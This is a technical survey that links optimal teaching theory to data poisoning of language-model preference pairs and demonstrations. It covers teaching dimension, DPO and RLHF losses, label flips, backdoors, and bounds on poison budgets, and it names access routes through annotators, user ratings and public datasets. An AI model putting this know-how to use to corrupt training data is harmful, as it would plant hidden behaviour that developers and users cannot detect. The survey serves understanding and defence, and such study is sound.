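# Optimal teaching theory and the poisoning of preference and demonstration data

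## Teaching sets, preference data and demonstrations

Optimal teaching theory, or machine teaching, is the study of how to choose training data so that a given learner ends up with a chosen model. It grew out of computational learning theory around 1990, when researchers asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs if the teacher already knows the right answer. The same mathematics applies to a teacher who wants the learner to end up with a harmful model. In computer security, such teaching is called data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data to alter what a model learns.

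The subject is relevant to language models because their developers rely on data that many other people write or judge. Some of these data are demonstrations, examples of desired behaviour such as an exemplary answer to a prompt. Others are preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. In the theory, everyone who contributes such data counts as one of the model's teachers.

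### The teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992; journal version 1995) introduced the field's basic measure. Its setup has a set of instances, such as emails, and a class *C* of concepts, where a concept is a rule that labels every instance positive or negative. The teacher knows which concept in the class is the target, while the learner knows only the class. The teacher shows labelled instances, and the learner is *consistent*, meaning that it adopts only concepts that agree with every example so far.

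A teaching set for the target is a set of examples that fits the target and no other concept in *C*. The teaching dimension of a target is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is that of its hardest target:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(c)}|T|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the collection of all teaching sets for the concept $c$, and $|T|$ is the number of examples in the set $T$.

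A threshold rule on the integers from 1 to 1,000 labels every integer from *t* upwards as positive, where *t* is also between 1 and 1,000. If the true threshold is 500, the teacher shows that 499 is negative and 500 is positive. The negative example rules out every threshold up to 499 and the positive one rules out every threshold from 501 upwards, leaving only 500. Thresholds at either end of the range need only one example, but all the others need two. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore two, and it would still be two if the integers ran up to a million.

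A learner without a teacher who can ask for the label of any integer can halve the range with each question, and so needs about ten questions, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. A learner who gets random examples must wait until both 499 and 500 appear. With uniform draws, this takes 1,500 examples on average, 500 until one of the two appears and another 1,000 until the other does. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the same example on the interval from 0 to 1 with a permitted error of 0.001. There, the teacher needs two examples, the learner who asks needs about ten, and the learner with random data needs on the order of 1,000.

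Teaching sometimes takes many more examples than this. The number depends on which rival concepts the examples have to exclude, and a very simple target can have many rivals. Goldman and Kearns give a class in which one concept labels every instance positive and each of the others labels a single, different instance negative. To teach the all-positive concept, the teacher must show every instance, because each example excludes only one rival, so 1,000 instances require 1,000 examples. Any other concept in the class can be taught with one example, the instance it labels negative.

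Finding the smallest teaching set is also computationally hard. Goldman and Kearns prove it equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. No known algorithm solves that problem efficiently in general, but a simple greedy method is a practical way to find a teaching set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

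Goldman and Kearns also require the teaching set to work for *every* consistent learner, so the teacher does not need to know the learner's algorithm. They added this condition to prevent collusion. Without it, the teacher and learner could agree in advance that, for example, the seventh instance stands for the seventh concept, whatever its label, and one example would be enough to teach any concept.

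### Machine teaching as an inverse problem

The computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu shifted the focus from every consistent learner to one particular learner. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes the task as finding an optimal training set when the learning algorithm and the target model are both given, and calls it an inverse problem to machine learning. Machine learning applies an algorithm *A* to a training set *D* to produce a model *A*(*D*). Machine teaching starts with the model the teacher wants and looks for the *D* that takes the least teaching effort to make *A* produce that model, or something close to it. In the simplest case, effort is the number of examples. Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a coded message, in which the target is the message, the training set is the code word, and the learning algorithm is a decoder that the teacher cannot change.

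The teacher gains a lot from knowing the decoder. Suppose the target is the line *y* = *x*, with slope 1. An ordinary least-squares learner learns the slope from a single example on the line, such as *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Ridge regression, a common variant, penalizes large slopes with weight λ, and from one example it returns the slope *xy*/(*x*² + λ). With λ = 1, the same example gives a slope of one half. A teacher who knows λ can compensate by showing *x* = 1, *y* = 2, which gives a slope of exactly 1. If the teacher believes that λ is 1 but it is really 2, the learner gets a slope of two thirds.

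Zhu and colleagues sort teachers by how much they know about the learner's training procedure. A clear-box teacher knows all of it: the loss function, the penalty weight and, for a learner that updates step by step, the starting parameters and the learning rate. A black-box teacher can only submit data and observe how well the result serves the teacher's purpose. A grey-box teacher knows part of the procedure, for instance that the learner uses ridge regression but not the value of λ. Such a teacher cannot reach the target exactly with any finite training set, but can work out λ by asking the learner for predictions between lessons. Most of this literature also assumes that the learner treats the data as an ordinary random sample, unaware that anyone is teaching it.

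In the ridge example, the point *x* = 1, *y* = 2 does not lie on the line that the teacher wants to teach. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who labels every example as the target would, from a lying teacher, who may give any example any label. A well-meaning teacher can have good reason to lie in this sense, and a malicious teacher can do damage using only correct labels. For security purposes, whether the labels are correct is therefore a poor guide to the teacher's intentions.

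### How developers train a language model on human data

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y* given a prompt *x*. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

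The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developers train the model to imitate demonstrations. For each prompt *x* and demonstrated answer *y*, they adjust the parameters θ to raise log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), one token at a time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-3, about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 prompts, and the recipe became standard.

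People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and developers exploit this by collecting preference pairs. To turn comparisons into a training signal they need a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of an annotator preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂ depends on the difference:

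$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

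Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two steps. The developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters φ that scores responses, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the label marks as better, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above its rival. Then they train the policy to score highly on the reward model without straying too far from where it started:

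$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The average is over prompts *x* and responses *y* that the policy produces. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for this step. They used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. No annotator labelled anything in the PPO step, so a poisoned label in RLHF can affect the policy only through the reward model.

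Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The second step of RLHF has a known exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this says that the reward equals β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy alone:

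$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the reward implicit in the policy. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that has become less likely. The other symbols are those of the two RLHF formulas, and the method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the update is stronger the more wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. A false label that contradicts what the model has learned therefore gets more weight than a true label that confirms it, and the surrounding true labels have to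 outnumber the false one to offset it. For example, once the model ranks a pair correctly with a reward difference of 2, the true label gets a weight of 0.12 and the reversed label a weight of 0.88. The loss for the reward model in RLHF behaves in the same way.

Preference training is no longer the final stage of training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Demonstrations and preference pairs still shape how a model answers on tasks that a program can't check.

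### The vocabulary of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly, as an attack on the training stage of a machine learning system. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training itself and hands over a finished model. Only data poisoning is a teaching problem. The poison budget is the number of examples the attacker may add or change, or their share of the whole training set. The clean data are the training data the attacker did not touch.

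A label flip reverses the label of a preference pair without changing either response. It takes no skill and leaves no odd text in the data. One act can also produce many flips. In Ouyang et al., annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so an annotator who reverses it mislabels all 36. In a clean-label attack, by contrast, the attacker chooses the examples but every label is correct.

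Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, while others want a particular answer to a particular question. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, style of writing or topic. In an early demonstration from 2017, an image classifier misread stop signs that carried a sticker and read all other signs normally. Backdoors are hard to find by testing for the same reason that "everything is positive" is hard to teach. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to try every input to be sure that there are no exceptions.

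The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, researchers compute this rate on inputs that contain the trigger, and it means little without the rate on the same inputs when the trigger is absent. Fendley and colleagues also report clean performance, the quality of the model on ordinary inputs, because an attack that visibly damages the model is likely to be noticed. When the model produces text, someone has to decide whether a response counts as an insult, for example, so two studies with different judges can report different success rates for the same model.

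### Who can reach the data

Annotators have the most direct access to the data, because they write the demonstrations and choose the labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired theirs through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors who deliver in weekly batches. The annotators who labelled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Because honest annotators disagree this often, a single label that looks wrong is weak evidence of dishonesty. Outsiders know little about how large developers check this work. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The balance between human labels and labels from other AI models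 is also unknown.

Users are also teachers when an application collects their thumbs up and thumbs down or has them choose the better of two answers. Some applications use these judgments in training, while others use them only for evaluation. Users may also supply the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from people trying out earlier versions of the model, and accepted no more than 200 from any one user account.

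The publisher of a dataset controls all of its prompts, responses and labels. Many teams fine-tune on material from crowdsourcing or open-source contributors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says that attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting these contributions. A publisher can also lose control of a dataset that consists of a list of web addresses. NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

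Finally, people who write web pages can influence pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that text that third parties inject into the web can enter pretraining data on a practical scale. The risk may be greater for languages with little text online, which are easier to saturate, and for projects that publish their sources and filters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) contrasts this with attacks on instruction and preference data, which require access to a later stage that arbitrary web participants do not have. This claim is too strong for developers that train on users' ratings or on a public dataset that accepts contributions, though it is fair for those that buy all their labels from a vendor.

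None of these people supplies the whole training set, as the teacher in the classical theory does. The threshold example shows how much this matters. Suppose the clean data contain every integer from 1 to 1,000 once, with labels that fit the true threshold of 500, and an attacker wants the learner to adopt 600. If the learner had no other data, the attacker would need only two examples, 599 labeled negative and 600 labeled positive. Adding these two examples to the clean data doesn't move the learner. No threshold now fits all the examples, and a learner that picks the threshold with the fewest errors stays at 500, which has one error, because 600 has 100. The attacker needs 101 copies of the false example at 599. An attacker who can flip existing labels needs only 51 flips, because each flip removes a true label as well as adding a false one. If the clean data contained every integer ten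 times, the attacker would need 1,001 copies or 501 flips.

A language model is a far more complicated learner than this, and an attacker rarely knows exactly how its developers will train it or how much clean data they have. What changes when the teacher is hostile and controls only part of the data?

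## Theory: poisoning as an optimal teaching problem

A poisoner starts with data that other people collected, must spend effort on each change, and usually wants the changes to be hard to notice. Mei and Zhu (2015) formulated this as an optimization problem in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*.

### One minimisation inside another

Let $D_0$ be the original training set and $D$ the altered one. The attacker wants a low *attacker risk* $R_A$, which measures how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants, for example as the squared distance between the learned weights and the target weights. The attacker also wants a low *effort* $E_A$, which measures how much $D$ differs from $D_0$. The learner, unaware of any of this, minimises its own objective $O_L$, usually its prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Together these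 give

$$\min_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\ R_A(\hat\theta)+E_A(D,D_0)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,O_L(D,\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model the learner arrives at, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of altered training sets the attacker can produce. A poison budget restricts $\mathcal{D}$, for example to sets that differ from $D_0$ in at most 50 examples. If $D_0$ is empty and effort is the number of examples, the problem becomes ordinary machine teaching.

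This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem because one minimisation sits inside the constraint of another. The attacker has to train the learner on each candidate $D$ to judge it, because in general no formula gives the trained model as a function of the data. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves all of them in reasonable time. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems include set cover and subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total.

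Many standard learners offer a way around this. If the learner's objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, a model minimises it exactly when the model satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a smooth objective with no restrictions on the model, they say only that the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta\, O_L(D,\hat\theta)=0$$

Mei and Zhu replace the learner's minimisation with its KKT conditions, which leaves a single minimisation with equations as constraints. To solve it, the attacker repeatedly shifts the data slightly in the direction that lowers risk plus effort, then retrains the learner on the shifted data.

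To find that direction, the attacker must know how the trained model moves when an example moves. The zero-gradient equation supplies the answer. It has to hold both before and after the change, so the model must shift by just enough to cancel the push from the altered example:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}=-\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}O_L\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta D}O_L$$

The first factor reflects how firmly the rest of the objective holds the model in place, and the second is the strength of the push.

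The method needs data that can change by small amounts, such as measurements, so it does not cover label flips. Even when the learner's problem is convex, the attacker's may not be, so the steps may end at a training set that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues criticise the method for this in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020). However, Mei and Zhu state that one of their attacks, on support vector machines, is a convex problem.

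### Two ways to flatten a line

A small regression shows the reduction at work. Five points have *x* = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and *y* = 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, so ordinary least squares finds a slope of −1. The attacker wants a slope of zero and may change only the *y* values, adding δ<sub>i</sub> to the *i*-th one. Because the *x* values average zero, the learner's zero-gradient condition for a flat line is that the sum of *x*<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>) equals zero. The original data contribute −10 to that sum, so the attacker needs

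$$\sum_i x_i\,\delta_i=10$$

The learner no longer appears in the problem. The attacker only has to satisfy this equation with the least effort, and the solution depends on how they measure effort.

| *x* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original *y* | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Change with least squared effort | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Change with least absolute effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

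If effort is the sum of the squared changes, large changes take disproportionately more effort, so the attacker does best to spread the changes in proportion to *x*. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, a unit of change takes the same effort at every point, so the attacker does best to change only an endpoint, where each unit moves the slope most. Each unit there adds 2 to the sum, so 5 units are enough. (Lowering the other endpoint by 5 works equally well.) The concentrated attack has an absolute effort of 5, against 6 for the spread-out one, but a squared effort of 25, against 10.

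Mei and Zhu ran both versions on a record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted slope was −0.1 days per year, a sign of warming that the imagined attacker wanted to hide. The best attack tilted the whole record slightly with squared effort, but changed only the last year with absolute effort. If the slope was exactly −0.1, the first attack changes no year by more than 5 days, while the second adds about 170 days of ice to 2000.

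An analyst looking for outliers would spot the second attack immediately but probably miss the first, even though both have the same learner and target. Mei and Zhu propose that defenders compute the optimal attack and have people check the data it would alter. In this example, that helps only if the defender correctly guesses how the attacker measures effort.

### Attacks on wine and spam classifiers

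Mei and Zhu also attacked two kinds of classifier. In both cases the attacker could change the features of the training examples but not their labels, and effort was proportional to the sum of the squared changes.

The first was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary that has a wide margin. It learned to tell better wines from worse ones using 1,600 wines with 11 measured features each. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that matters. As a baseline, Mei and Zhu moved every wine to the nearest point at which the target model would have zero loss. Both attacks reached the target, the baseline with an effort of 515 and the optimized attack with 370, or 28% less. The optimized attack mainly changed the alcohol values. An SVM's weights depend only on examples within the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, so changes to any other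 wine have no effect.

The second was a spam filter based on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The data set had 4,601 emails with 57 features each, most of them word frequencies, and the attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". Setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email, the obvious method, took an effort of 390. The optimized attack took 232, about 40% less, by lowering the frequency in spam and raising it in legitimate email until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

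These savings are relative to simple baselines, and the attacker had unusual freedom. It could change any training example and set its features to any value, even a negative word frequency. Someone who can only send new emails to a spam filter can do neither. The experiments therefore show that optimization reduces the attacker's effort, but not how much of a training set an outsider would have to control.

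### Choosing which labels to flip

Labels cannot change by small amounts, so gradient steps do not apply to them. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) instead treat the attack as a choice among possible label flips. Each flip has a penalty, such as the risk of detection, and a gain, the amount by which it lowers the target model's loss on the training data. For logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, the gain of flipping label *y* is −*y* *h*\*(*x*), where *h*\*(*x*) is the target model's score for the example. The gain is positive only if the target model predicts the opposite label, and it then grows with the size of the score.

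Finding the best set of flips within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy method, which repeatedly takes the flip with the highest gain per unit of budget, is much faster. Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that it obtains at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible total gain. The guarantee depends on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which an item adds no more to a collection than it would to any part of that collection.

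The guarantee covers the gain, not the model the learner ends up with. Mei and Zhu point out in a footnote that lowering the target model's loss encourages the learner to choose it but doesn't ensure that it will, because another model may fit the altered labels even better.

The flips nevertheless worked in their experiment. The data were 699 breast tumours with nine features each, and the attacker wanted to reverse the weight of one feature while keeping the others. With random costs of 1 to 10 per flip and a budget of 700, enough for at least 70 flips, the greedy attack moved that weight towards its target much faster than random flips did. The attack worked on both logistic regression and an SVM. The other weights kept their signs and changed by no more than 0.2.

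The same greedy method applies to adding examples. Mei and Zhu attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training example. The classifier had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could add 40 images from a pool, all labelled as 1s. The greedy method chose only images of 7s and spread them out. A false example in an empty region has few test images near it, while in a crowded region the correctly labelled 7s are often closer to the test images. The 40 images were less than 1% of the training data and changed the classifier's answer on roughly 4% of the validation images. On hotel reviews, 40 false examples were about 2% of the data and changed roughly 14% of the answers.

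A nearest-neighbour learner labels each point by its closest training example, so a false example determines the predictions in its own neighbourhood however many clean examples lie elsewhere. The false examples had to outweigh the clean ones for the threshold learner because it counts errors over all the data.

### The teaching dimension of learners that minimise a loss

The original definition of the teaching dimension assumes a learner that keeps every concept consistent with the data. For thresholds on a continuous line, this makes the teaching dimension infinite, because infinitely many thresholds fit between any two examples and no finite set leaves just one. But an SVM chooses the midpoint between the two examples, so two are enough to teach it any threshold.

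Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, therefore define the teaching dimension for a particular learning algorithm, as the size of the smallest training set from which that algorithm returns exactly the target. Their learners give each feature a weight and minimise a total loss plus a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i^\top\theta,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

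The weights are θ, the score of example *i* is $x_i^\top\theta$, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table gives results for learners without a constant term. In it, θ\* is the target, assumed to be nonzero, and the brackets mean rounding up.

| Learner | Examples to teach exact weights | Examples to teach only the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | not applicable |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖θ\*‖²⌉ | 1 |
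| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖θ\*‖² / 0.2785⌉ | 1 |

The constant 0.2785 comes from the zero-gradient condition. Let *t*<sub>i</sub> = *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>θ\*, which is positive if the target classifies example *i* correctly and larger the more confidently it does so. Multiplying the condition for logistic regression by θ\* gives

$$\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i}{1+e^{t_i}}$$

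The left side is the penalty's pull towards zero, and each example on the right can offset only part of it. An example contributes little if it is near the boundary, where *t* is small, or far on the correct side, where the learner already has almost no loss. The contribution is largest at about *t* = 1.28, where the fraction equals 0.2785. For an SVM the corresponding maximum is 1, and for ridge regression there is no maximum, because the teacher can make *y* as large as necessary. With λ = 1 and ‖θ\*‖² = 4, ridge regression needs one example, an SVM needs four and logistic regression needs 15.

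These formulas do not depend on the number of features, so a teacher can steer a learner with a million weights using as few examples as one with ten, provided the total size of the target is the same. The teacher needs far fewer examples if it cares only about the learner's decisions. Halving all the weights leaves the decision boundary where it is, so the teacher can shrink the target until one example is enough, or two for a learner with a constant term.

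Liu and Zhu write that the teaching dimension quantifies the difficulty of data poisoning. This is true only when there are no clean data, because the attacker then has only the penalty to overcome.

### Reaching a target when there are clean data

Suya and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of poison examples for an attacker who can only add to the clean data. Leaving out the penalty term, their argument compares the target $\theta_p$ with any rival model θ. If the rival has a lower total loss *L* on the clean data $D_c$, the poison must make up the difference, and one example can contribute no more than the largest gap between the two models' losses on any possible input. The number *m* of poison examples therefore satisfies

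$$m\ \ge\ \frac{L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta;D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]}$$

for every rival that does better on the clean data. In the threshold example, the true threshold of 500 makes no errors on the clean data and the target of 600 makes 100. One example can favour the target by at most one error, so the bound is 100. At 100 the two models tie, which is why the attacker needed 101.

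Suya and colleagues also built an attack with a convergence guarantee. It repeatedly trains a model on the current data, finds the example on which that model's loss most exceeds the target model's, and adds that example to the data. For a convex loss with a suitable penalty, they prove that this maximum excess shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*T*)/*T* after *T* additions. The proof covers every target that the learner could reach from some training set.

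They tested it on linear classifiers. One task used 15,682 census records to predict whether a person has a high income, and the attacker wanted an SVM to classify one low-income group as high-income. For three such groups, the attack cut accuracy from 100% to at most 0.5% by adding between 1,866 and 2,163 examples, 12% to 14% of the clean data. Any attack would have needed at least 1,667 to 1,863 examples, depending on the group, to produce the same models. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images, adding 32 examples (1.8%) raised the error rate to about 10%, and the lower bound was 15.

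An earlier attack with the same target and number of examples often did far worse. Against logistic regression, it left accuracy on one of the income groups at 95.8%, while the new attack reduced it to 0.5%. A weak attack can make a learner look robust when it isn't. A lower bound avoids this problem, but Suya and colleagues could compute theirs only for SVMs.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a minimum that is easier to compute. They call a target reachable if some poison makes the average gradient at the target zero over the clean and poisoned data together. For logistic regression without a penalty, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples must be at least

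$$\tau=\max\Big\{\frac{\langle w,\,g\rangle}{0.2785},\ 0\Big\}$$

where *w* is the target and *g* is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at *w*. The product ⟨*w*, *g*⟩ is the rate at which the clean loss would rise if all the target's weights grew in proportion. The constant is the same as in Liu and Zhu's formula and for the same reason: each example can contribute only so much. The resistance now comes from the clean data instead of the penalty. A reward model that fits preference pairs with a linear score is a logistic learner too, so the same limit applies to it.

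Least-squares regression has no such minimum. The attacker can reach any target with an arbitrarily small share of the data, because one sufficiently extreme example can outweigh any number of ordinary ones. The altered final year had this effect in the lake record.

A one-weight example shows how much the minimum number of poison examples depends on the exact target and the permitted inputs. Suppose every clean example has *x* = 1 and a positive label, and the attacker wants logistic regression to learn a negative weight, which reverses every decision. For a target of −1, the attacker needs 2.6 poison examples per clean one. For a target of −0.1, which leads to the same decisions with less confidence, the attacker needs only 0.19 per clean example, but they must be at about *x* = 12.8, far from all the clean data. If the developer rejects anything beyond *x* = 1, the attacker needs 1.1 per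 clean example for this target, which is a majority of the training data.

### What carries over to neural networks

The theory so far assumes that the attacker knows the learner, that the learner's loss is convex, and that the attacker wants one specific model. A neural network's loss is not convex. Its gradient can be zero at many models, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the order of the data. Lu and colleagues show that a zero average gradient is still necessary for a neural network to settle at a target, but no longer guarantees that training will end there. Suya and colleagues' convergence proof does not apply to non-convex losses.

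Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. For each image classifier, they first computed a damaging set of weights by altering the trained network directly, then searched for poison examples that would lead ordinary training to those weights. They made these examples by altering real training images without changing the labels. The table shows the resulting accuracy loss, in percentage points, for three amounts of poison relative to the clean data and for the amount τ given by their formula.

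| Network and data | Clean accuracy | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Poison equal to τ | Weights altered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 (τ = 98%) | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 (τ = 129%) | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 (τ = 108%) | 24.77 |

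At τ, the poison did nearly as much damage as altering the weights directly, so the zero-gradient condition is a good practical guide even without convexity. The values of τ in the table come from the formula for two classes, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive, but they are not proven minimums. The minimum they prove is about four times smaller for the first two networks and about 11 times smaller for the third.

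The assumption of one specific target is weaker. To get close to the chosen weights, the attacker needed at least about as much poison as there were clean data. But with only 3%, the attacker did more than half of the full damage to both ResNets, whereas an earlier attack with the same 3% had lowered ResNet-18's performance by only 5.54 points. Even if reaching an exact target takes a large minimum amount of poison, that therefore gives a developer little protection against an attacker who would settle for something similar.

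These results still depend on knowing the learner. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the clean data and knows the network's architecture, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Some of the poison was also easy to recognise because its pixel values lay outside the range of real images. When they restricted the poisoned digits to that range, the accuracy loss at 10% poison fell from 20.10 to 12.50 points.

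Someone who poisons public data faces a further difficulty because many developers may train on the same data in different ways. Zhu and colleagues note that one teaching set generally cannot teach several different learners perfectly, so the teacher has to optimize for either the average learner or the worst case. In the earlier ridge example, a point tuned to one penalty produced the wrong slope under another.

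Attackers of language models rarely have a reason to want particular weights. Zhu and colleagues describe a looser version of the problem, in which the trained model only has to meet a condition, such as giving a certain answer to a certain input. Many settings of a large network's weights can meet such a condition, and the attacker needs to reach only one. Lu and colleagues' definition allows for this by counting an attack as successful if any model in a chosen set is reachable. They concede that checking a very ambitious set may be computationally infeasible. To show that a language model is safe from a given poison budget, a developer would have to rule out every setting of the weights that produces the unwanted behaviour, but a lower bound for one target rules out only that target.

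## Theory: the fewest demonstrations that teach a chosen policy

A learner can use demonstrations in two ways. In behaviour cloning, it copies them by training a policy to predict the demonstrated action from the situation, much as a classifier learns to predict labels from images. SFT is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions would have been best, then works out a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. A learned reward carries over to new surroundings, so an attacker who corrupts it can cause wrong actions where nobody gave demonstrations.

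### Each demonstration removes half-spaces

The theory is simplest for linear learners. A linear cloner describes each action *a* in state *s* by a list of features φ(*s*, *a*), and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of features. A demonstration of *a* therefore rules out all weights *w* that score some other action *b* at least as highly. The remaining weights satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b)\big)>0\qquad\text{for every } b\neq a$$

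The bracket is the feature difference between the chosen and the rejected action. Each inequality removes a half-space of weights bounded by a plane through the origin. With four possible actions, one demonstration removes three half-spaces. The weights that remain after all the demonstrations form the version space, and teaching succeeds if every weight vector in it produces the target policy.

IRL has the same geometry, but the learner has to consider what follows an action. If the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, the condition becomes

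$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)}\big)\ge 0\qquad\text{for every } b$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ adds up the features of all the states that the learner expects to visit after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the demonstrated policy from then on. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later states less weight. The rewards that meet this condition in every state are those for which the policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call them the policy's behavioural equivalence class. No set of demonstrations can single out one reward within the class (doubling all the weights, for example, changes no action), but the teacher only needs the learner to end up somewhere inside it.

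They illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The exit is at the top left, the cell beside it is grey, and the others are white. From the top right, the optimal policy goes down and around the grey cell, entering three white cells instead of one grey one. With γ = 0.9, this detour is worthwhile only if entering a grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as entering a white one. A single demonstration from the top right conveys this bound, and so teaches the whole policy. A demonstration of the same policy from another cell may show only that grey is no better than white.

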